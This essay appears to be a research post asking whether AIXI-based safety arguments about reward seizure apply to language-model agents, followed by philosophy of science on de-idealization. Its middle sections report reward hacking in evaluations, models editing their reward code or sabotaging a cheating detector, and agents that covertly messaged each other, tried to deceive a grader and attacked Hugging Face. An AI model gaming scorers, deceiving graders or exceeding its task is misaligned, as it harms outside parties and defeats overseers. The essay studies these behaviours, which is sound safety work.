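In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* and the discussion below it, Wyeth concedes that reinforcement learning produces behavior without an explicit planner to inspect. He doubts that trained systems will stay separate from reward. Developers want agents that work for weeks and learn on the job, which would mean updating them many times during a task. A competent agent could probably work out from the updates how well it is doing, and developers might show it its rewards. It would then receive reward as part of its input, as AIXI does.

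His second reply concerns goals that match reward in training but differ from it later. For example, an agent might pursue reward until the year changes and something else afterwards. Wyeth asks why its abilities would carry over to the new year if its goal did not. He argues that training has pushed the agent towards reward across a huge range of tasks and several changes of setting, and that researchers worry about neural networks only because they generalize well.

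This argument works against bizarre goals like the one with the date, but less well against simple ones, such as making the tests pass. An agent with a mistaken belief about arithmetic fails at tasks, and training corrects it. An agent whose goal is to pass the tests gets full reward as long as passing them and earning reward coincide. Good generalization doesn't favour either goal, since both are easy to describe and fit the data.

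Other researchers object that AIXI cannot express this problem at all, because its goal is fixed by definition. Wyeth answers that AIXI must learn what produces its rewards, and a bad prior could leave it permanently convinced of a wildly wrong explanation. It would still maximize expected reward, but from outside it might look much like a trained system with the wrong goal. He says he is confused about how far the parallel goes. He also says that results about AIXI hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best, so the guarantees worth transferring are those that hold despite constant factors. This is a severe restriction, since in Golden Handcuffs a constant of 20 bits multiplies the imagined loss the guarantee requires by about a million.

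### Reward as a message

The commenter who separated the two claims about convergence also objects that developers use reward to tell a system what they want, whereas in the problem AIXI solves, reward is just a number to maximize. On this view, it is unsurprising that the agents Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe disregard what the number was supposed to convey, since their problem doesn't require them to take it into account.

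On this view, developers use current methods because they handle the communication fairly well. Pretraining on human text makes it easier to predict what a system will learn from a reward, and short episodes make it easier for developers to judge what to reward. They would move to longer tasks only if reward stayed informative. The commenter challenges AIXI's defenders to describe a series of agents, each better than the one before at working out what people want, in which the last agent stops caring what they want.

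The commercial pressure behind this objection is real, since customers don't want agents that ignore their instructions. But developers can keep reward informative only where they notice that it has gone wrong. Evaluators can measure how often agents score well without doing what they were asked to do.

### Measured rates of cheating

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, was published in 2025 by METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models. It reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on more general software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could usually see how the scoring worked.

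In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for coding problems so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A program could then pass only by violating the instructions, which removed most of the guesswork about what counts as cheating. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time.

Both studies used models that are now old. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

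| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating removed all data on several of the most informative long tasks. The summary gives no overall percentage for the cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects the rate, so a comparison between models partly measures how they respond to particular instructions. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, although METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

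METR found Sol's open misbehavior reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI can detect cheating and crude concealment, it could probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. But a future model that cheated much less might have become honest or learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating is also the weak point in the argument that developers keep reward informative, because training against the cheating they detect doesn't remove it.

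### Seven hundred agents and an imaginary grader

The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to obtain a secret string of characters by using one particular weakness in a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved that way.

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises investigating an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent were instances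 of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents had worked out early how to obtain the secret strings without solving their tasks. They held back because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts to see how they had got the strings. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to deceive that grader, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so any of these agents could have got full marks by handing in the string. EHO Musings, a newsletter, quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents did all this for "no improvement on evaluation score". The newsletter puts much of the blame on the set-up, in which an agent with an impossible task and a huge budget got no credit for reporting that the task could not be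 done.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifiers, which could assign an agent more than one motive, tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

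GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, produced these classifications. The researchers had too little time to check them in detail and could not rule out that the model had misled them. The figures also do not give a rate of misbehavior, because most of the agents OpenAI launched never found the messages.

### Three motives, one behavior

An agent that games a scorer may be seeking reward. It may instead be pursuing something that coincided with reward in training, such as a passed check. Or it may want to finish its task and not care about the rules. The table shows how three agents, each with only one of these motives, would behave.

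| What the agent seeks | The task can't be done properly, but the scorer can be fooled | The agent learns that the check no longer affects its reward | Someone offers full reward for leaving the task undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Fools the scorer | Ignores the check | Accepts |
| A passed check | Fools the scorer | Still makes the check pass | Declines |
| A finished task, by any route | Takes a forbidden route | Still takes the forbidden route | Declines |

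Nearly all the evidence from evaluations comes from the first situation, in which the three agents are hard to tell apart. The last column is close to Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Neither METR's results nor the counts from 2025 show that any model meets that definition.

The July incident is slightly more informative. An agent that only wanted the string would have submitted it once it had it, so a desire to finish the task by any route does not fit these agents well. They cared how a grader would judge them. It is impossible to tell whether they wanted the score or only the pass, because they believed that the two went together. The incident also took place during an evaluation, so the score may not have been a training reward.

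Some agents ran experiments to find out where their score came from, as we would expect from the magic-box argument. But in several of these experiments the agent had to end its own run, so only the others could use the result. An agent that maximizes its own reward has no reason to do that unless its reward is already lost. Many of the agents that volunteered thought theirs was, and one described its own utility as "maybe already near zero". Another agent called off its experiment minutes before submitting, after estimating that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. This behavior fits reward-seeking. But agents also shared discoveries freely when they had nothing to gain, and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that some of their training had rewarded collaboration, so a learned habit of helping is probably part of the explanation.

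The original conclusion about reward intervention therefore cannot be stated for a network that has no fixed reward objective and may receive no reward while it works. The evidence instead supports a claim about behavior, that agents trained on scores often interfere with the scoring when a task is hard and the scorer is within reach. Such interference alone can cause serious harm, as it did to Hugging Face. The evidence does not support the further conclusion that the agent would take everyone's energy to protect its reward forever, because that requires an agent that wants reward without limit.

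### What agents learn from rewarded cheating

Training experiments can give better evidence about motive because the researchers control what the model is rewarded for. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery and moving on to altering a checklist. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The model edited that code in well under 1 per cent of trials, though it had never been trained to do so, and the same model without the earlier training never did. Mild gaming can therefore lead to reward intervention proper. The model edited the code rarely even though the opportunity was in plain view, which also fits Turner's expectation that most trained agents won't intervene on their reward.

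In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in settings unrelated to scores. When asked to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12 per cent of cases.

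When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 per cent. An ideal reward maximizer would treat the remark only as evidence about its rewards. Here the remark changed the model's wider behavior even though the rewards were much the same with and without it. As Turner had argued, the developers' rewards did not by themselves determine the model's goals, though this did little to make the version trained without the remark safer.

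### Whether language models have utilities

The expected-utility agent raises a separate question, which is whether a language model's choices fit any utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes described in a sentence or two, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their statistical model treats the utility of outcome $x$ as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that

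$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time. Larger language models fitted this pattern better. They were less likely to go round in circles by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and they valued gambles more nearly at the average of the possible outcomes.

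Some of the fitted utilities were startling, such as those that assigned different values to human lives in different countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that such results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues had required models to choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues let a model say that it valued both equally, much of the apparent preference disappeared.

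Forcing a model to choose can make indifference look like a preference, but it doesn't obviously explain why larger models contradict themselves less. The bigger problem for the reward question is that answers about imagined outcomes have no consequences for the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could say that the attack was outside their task and continue anyway. A better test would ask the model for its preference, then lower its score if it acts on that preference.

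## Whether the corrections can be made one at a time

McMullin's defence of Galilean idealization assumes that scientists can remove one distortion without changing the rest of the model. Most work on bounded agents removes one idealization at a time. AIXItl limits computation, logical induction drops logical omniscience, and quantilizers drop exact optimization. Language-model agents lack all three idealizations, and nobody developed them by correcting AIXI step by step. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such correction is possible.

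### The stepwise view

McMullin wanted a theoretical reason for each complication that scientists add back to an idealized model. Luo and Chua note that he distrusted the early methods for removing infinities from quantum field theory. The predictions were excellent, but nobody could justify the corrections theoretically, so he considered the model itself suspect.

The Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak held a similar view. *Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan 2019) calls it a classic example of the belief that idealization can be reversed. Nowak thought that Galileo, Darwin and Marx succeeded because they began by studying only the most important relationships. A scientist then returns to the real world by dropping the idealizing conditions one by one, which Nowak called concretization. After a few corrections, the scientist drops all the remaining conditions together and treats their joint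 effect as an error no larger than some threshold ε.

The falling ball fits this description well. Air barely changed the dense ball's fall time over 20 metres, and letting gravity weaken with height would add only a few millionths of a second. A physicist can stop there and allow an error margin of, say, a hundredth of a second for height, the Earth's rotation and a light breeze. Each step makes the model more accurate, and the physicist can return to the simpler model at any time.

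### Four kinds of work

Knuuttila and Morgan object that scientists often begin with a simple, abstract idea rather than by simplifying the complicated world, so there is no earlier, fuller model to return to. This is true of AIXI, which Hutter built by combining Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory, not by removing the limits of a working agent.

Knuuttila and Morgan divide de-idealization into four kinds of work, with examples from economics. One is recomposing, which means rearranging a model's parts after adding a cause it had omitted. The new cause may change how the old parts work, and many small omissions may add up to a large one. Veness and colleagues ran into this problem with AIXI when they had to add random exploration after shortening its planning horizon.

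Reformulating a model changes its mathematical form. Early game theorists could describe the same game as a table of payoffs, a tree of decisions or a set of solutions in space, and each form suits different corrections. The parts of a model may also depend on its form to work together. Economists can separate the parts of a model whose equations apply one after another, but not those of a model whose equations must all hold at once. Logical induction is a reformulation, since Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the usual laws of probability with a market.

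Concretizing gives an abstract concept definite content. Health economists, for example, turned utility into quality-adjusted life years, where a year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0. A treatment that raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years is then worth two quality-adjusted life years. But this assumes that a step from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as one from 0.8 to 0.9, which is doubtful. AIXI's reward also needs to be made concrete. In a real system it could be the number an operator types, the number a computer stores, or a factor that scales a change to a network's weights, and "seizing the reward" would mean something different in each case.

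Situating a model means fitting it to a particular setting. When economists moved the supply-and-demand model from goods to labour, they began to speak of "voluntary unemployment", as if people without jobs had chosen leisure even when there were no vacancies. The term "reward intervention" could mislead in the same way when researchers apply it to language-model agents, since an agent that deceives a grader during an evaluation may not be receiving any reward.

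Even a correction that sounds simple, such as taking away an agent's perfect knowledge, can require most of this work. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an "economic man" with perfect knowledge and foresight, and he later remarked that this man was really a slot machine, with no intelligence. Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that a more realistic version would need intelligence and reasoning power, which is a considerable problem in artificial intelligence. Similarly, AIXI never has to decide which calculations are worth doing, so limiting its computation requires a way to choose them, which the original theory lacks.

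### Models that do not come apart

Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, makes a more radical objection. People often defend an idealized model by saying that its accurate parts account for its success and its inaccurate parts distort only what is irrelevant. Rice argues that this defence assumes that the real system divides into relevant and irrelevant features, that the model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the accurate parts correspond to the relevant features.

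He gives the ideal gas law as an example of a model that cannot be divided this way. It assumes that molecules take up no space, never attract each other and have statistically independent velocities. These false assumptions allow physicists to use the central limit theorem, which gives the velocities a bell-shaped distribution. Without the assumptions the mathematics no longer applies, so the model has no accurate part that could be used separately.

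Another of his examples is the Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics. If two versions of a gene have frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, the model predicts that 36 per cent of the next generation will have two copies of the first, 48 per cent one of each and 16 per cent two copies of the second. The model assumes an infinite population. In a real population of 50, chance alone would typically move the frequency of 0.6 by about 0.05 in one generation, so the assumption distorts something that matters to evolution.

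Rice's argument applies to Solomonoff's guarantee. No computable predictor can match that guarantee, so limiting the computation means losing it. But the argument about the delusion box doesn't depend on computing power, so it still holds after the same correction. Whether AIXI's idealizations can be removed one at a time therefore depends on which conclusion one wants to keep.

Rice still thinks a thoroughly distorted model can explain a real system if the two share a pattern, even if the pattern has very different causes in each. AIXI would test where its reward comes from, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran experiments on their scoring. But the causes also matter for safety, because agents with different motives may behave alike only until circumstances change.

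### Two replies

Peruzzi and Cevolani (2021), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, reply that economists make such corrections all the time. In their case study, they start with the Bertrand model of competition between a few firms and treat two other models as de-idealized versions of it. In the simplest Bertrand model, two firms with equal costs sell identical goods and undercut each other until the price equals the cost.

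A small example shows how one could relax the assumption that the goods are identical. Two shops pay $10 for each item and have 50 customers each when their prices are equal. A shop loses $k$ customers for every dollar by which its price exceeds the other's. If it charges $p$ and its rival charges $p'$, its profit is $(p-10)\,(50-k(p-p'))$, and the price at which neither shop wants to change is

$$p = 10 + \frac{50}{k}$$

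The price is $12 if 25 customers switch per dollar of price difference, and $10.10 if 500 do. The correction changes one assumption and keeps Bertrand's model as a special case, the limit in which customers react to the slightest price difference.

A case study like this refutes the claim that no economic model can be corrected in steps, but it does not show that most can. Knuuttila and Morgan say only that reversals are not easy.

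Luo and Chua defend de-idealization by weakening what it requires. They agree with the critics that nobody can return to a full description of the world, because we only ever have models. But they argue that to trust an inference, scientists need only show that the idealized model is close enough, in the relevant respects, to a more realistic one, which may contain idealizations of its own. A stick figure, for example, is good enough for studying how people swing their arms when they walk but useless for studying facial expressions.

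They describe three ways to check an inference. The most exact is to vary a parameter within one family of models. For the ideal gas law, this family is the van der Waals equation:

$$\left(P + \frac{a n^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Here $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. The number $a$ measures the attraction between molecules and $b$ the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the two equations give pressures that differ by 0.4 per cent. In half a litre, the ideal law gives about 50 bar and the corrected one about 40. This is one of Rice's own examples, but Luo and Chua only have to say when the ideal law is safe to use, not which part of it is accurate.

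They admit that this method sometimes fails, either because no parameter corresponds to the false assumption or because the result jumps at the limit. The result jumps in Suwandi's example with two equally likely tasks, where even the smallest error makes the learned agent fail a task that the ideal agent never fails.

Another method is to look for the same feature in models built on different assumptions. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities occur under general conditions, without the perfect symmetry that physicists had suspected of producing them in earlier models of black holes. Turner and Tadepalli similarly proved, without assuming optimality, a version of the claim that agents keep their options open. Luo and Chua also allow comparisons between fields, such as between gravitational and electromagnetic waves, if the things compared are similar physically as well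 as mathematically. A comparison of AIXI with language models should meet a similar standard.

The last method is to compare a series of refined predictions with measurements. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation one step further and accounted for the difference. If a refinement widens the gap between prediction and measurement, that is a reason to reject it. This method would be hard to use on AIXI today, because none of the nine tests of MC-AIXI-CTW gave it a chance to tamper with its reward. Language-model agents are not refinements of AIXI, so we can't use them to track how its errors change from version to version.

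### Corrected, rebuilt or compared

A case counts as a correction if setting some quantity to its ideal value gives back the ideal agent. If researchers kept the task but replaced the mechanism, they rebuilt the agent. If engineers developed a system independently of AIXI, we can only compare the two.

| Case | What happens at the ideal setting | Relation to AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI within ε of optimal | With ε = 0, the agent is exactly optimal | Corrected |
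| AIXItl | Hutter expects it to approach AIXI "in some sense" as its limits grow | Corrected, with a search for proofs added |
| Exact planner with a trained predictor | With good coverage, the bound on its loss falls to zero as the training error does | Corrected |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | The search becomes exact, but the suffix trees do not become the universal mixture | Search corrected, world model rebuilt |
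| Logical inductor and the auction-based agent | No setting turns the market or the auction into AIXI | Rebuilt |
| Chess programs and language-model agents | No known setting | Compared |

Some agents are instead corrected versions of the expected-utility maximizer. An agent penalized for each bit of departure from its default becomes a maximizer as the penalty falls to zero. Golden Handcuffs and the robot in the off-switch game do not belong in the table because their designers kept the ideal agent's powers and changed its prior or its goal.

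A conclusion about the ideal agent can carry over to a corrected agent with a known margin of error, as Suwandi's bound shows for the ideal agent's expected reward. The conclusion needs a new proof if the agent is rebuilt, and evidence from the system itself if the system was developed separately. The philosopher Uskali Mäki distinguishes idealizations that are early steps towards a better model from the use of a model as a benchmark, and AIXI is currently a benchmark in this second sense for language-model agents.

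### The theory of second best

Even a correction that works as intended can make the result worse. An optimum usually requires several conditions at once, such as every price equaling the cost of production. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer best. The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* gives the example of a monopolist that charges more than its costs.

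Suppose a train ride and a bus ride each cost $4 to provide. There are 100 travellers, who each value the train at $12 and the bus at $10, and they choose whichever leaves them better off after paying the fare. If both fares are $4, everyone takes the train, and the total benefit minus the total cost is 100 × (12 − 4) = $800. (Fares only move money from one person to another, so they do not affect this total.)

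Now a monopolist raises the train fare to $8. If the bus still charges its cost of $4, everyone takes the bus, and the total falls to 100 × (10 − 4) = $600. If the bus charges $7, which is also more than its cost, everyone goes back to the train and the total is $800 again. Once one fare is wrong, getting the other one right makes things worse. (In most cases, a second departure recovers only part of the loss.)

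*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* criticizes how policy analysts use the theory, but says that in practice, if there are two or more violations, nobody can be sure that removing one will help, and adding another might help.

Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, warns against reading too much into the theorem. It applies only to quantities that trade off against each other and whose values depend on each other. If the train and the bus served different towns, the bus should charge its cost whatever the train charged. The theorem also concerns the ratios between quantities, so some of them may still have their ideal values in the best achievable state.

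An accurate model and exact planning are two such conditions for an agent, because the value of planning depends on the model. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 plans. One is worth 0.8, one is worth nothing, and the rest are worth 0.5 each. A flawed model rates every plan correctly except the worthless one, which it rates at 0.9. The table shows the agent's expected result if it picks the plan its model rates highest, either from all 1,000 or from a random sample.

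| Plans compared | Accurate model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.530 | 0.477 |
| 10 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

Comparing more plans always helps with the accurate model and always hurts with the flawed one, because a more thorough search is more likely to find the flawed model's one mistake. Suwandi's planner that always chose twenty zeros failed for this reason, and search pathology in games has a related cause. The example depends on the flawed model overrating a bad plan, and it is not a direct application of Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, which assumes quantities that vary smoothly.

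Quantilizing can be the better policy for an agent whose model or utility function may be wrong, even though it looks like a failure to optimize by the ideal agent's standard.

### When the ideal is a norm

Expected-utility theory is also a standard for how an agent ought to choose. A planet that strays from its predicted orbit shows that the prediction was wrong, but when a person accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money, the fault may lie with the person. So when a machine departs from expected utility, the theory is not clearly wrong, and changing it to describe the machine better could simply lower the standard.

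The philosopher Mark Colyvan argued in 2013 that many supposed norms of rationality are idealizations of the ordinary scientific kind, which theorists adopt to make their work easier. Logical omniscience is a good candidate, because a theory that allows someone to be uncertain about a distant digit of π they have not calculated is both more realistic and a better norm. Exact optimization is a less clear case. A robot that takes the worse of two routes because it has no time to compare them is not to blame, but the other route would still have been better.

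Julia Staffel argued in 2019 that thinkers who cannot be perfectly coherent still benefit from being less incoherent. For example, someone might be willing to pay a total of $1.10 for two bets, one that pays $1 if a claim is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. Buying both guarantees a loss of 10 cents, and lowering either price by 5 cents halves that loss.

How they become more coherent also affects their accuracy. Suppose someone gives a true claim a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.4. The squared errors add up to 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. Lowering only the first probability to 0.6 makes the two coherent but raises the total error to 0.32. Lowering both by 0.1 also makes them coherent and reduces the error to 0.18. If the claim had been false, lowering both would still have reduced the error, from 1.00 to 0.98.

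*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2020) extends Lipsey and Lancaster's result to the choice of normative principles. Schwarz suggests that we should still get as close as we can to an unreachable ideal, provided we measure closeness in things that are good in themselves and of which more is always better. Exact planning is a poor measure by that test, because planning is good only for what it achieves.

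The safety conclusions drawn from ideal agents are mostly predictions, such as that an advanced agent will take control of its reward. A norm supports a prediction only with the further premise that real machines will come to follow it. Developers have reasons to build agents that choose better, but it has to be shown that these reasons apply to the particular improvement the prediction relies on. For example, an agent can become much better at its tasks without coming to want reward.

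### Whether the order matters

If two corrections affect each other, the apparent effect of one depends on whether the other has already been made. The off-switch game shows how this can change a conclusion about safety. In the earlier case, the risk of harm is 20 per cent and the human errs 1 per cent of the time. If the robot knows this and always takes the best option, it waits for her, and she gets 7.88 on average. If it tosses a coin between waiting and acting at once, she gets 5.94, so dropping exact optimization makes her worse off by 1.94.

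Suppose instead that we drop accurate beliefs first, so that the robot puts the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent. A robot that always takes the option it thinks is best bypasses her, and she gets 4. With a robot that tosses a coin, she still gets 5.94. This time, dropping exact optimization makes her better off by 1.94. Both orders end with the same robot, but they give opposite answers about whether dropping exact optimization helps her.

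The order also matters to developers, who start with a limited agent and improve it. Suppose the agent in the 1,000-plan example has the flawed model and compares ten plans. If its developers improve the planning first, its expected result falls from 0.498 to zero and recovers only when they correct the model. If they correct the model first, each step improves the result. They may not be able to tell whether the model is flawed, because the two models give almost the same results when the agent compares ten plans.

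The remedy for a safety conclusion is to check it both with and without the other idealizations. Unlimited computation, logical omniscience and exact optimization can each be kept or removed, which gives eight combinations, though some may not describe a coherent agent. A conclusion that holds in every coherent combination does not depend on the order of the corrections.
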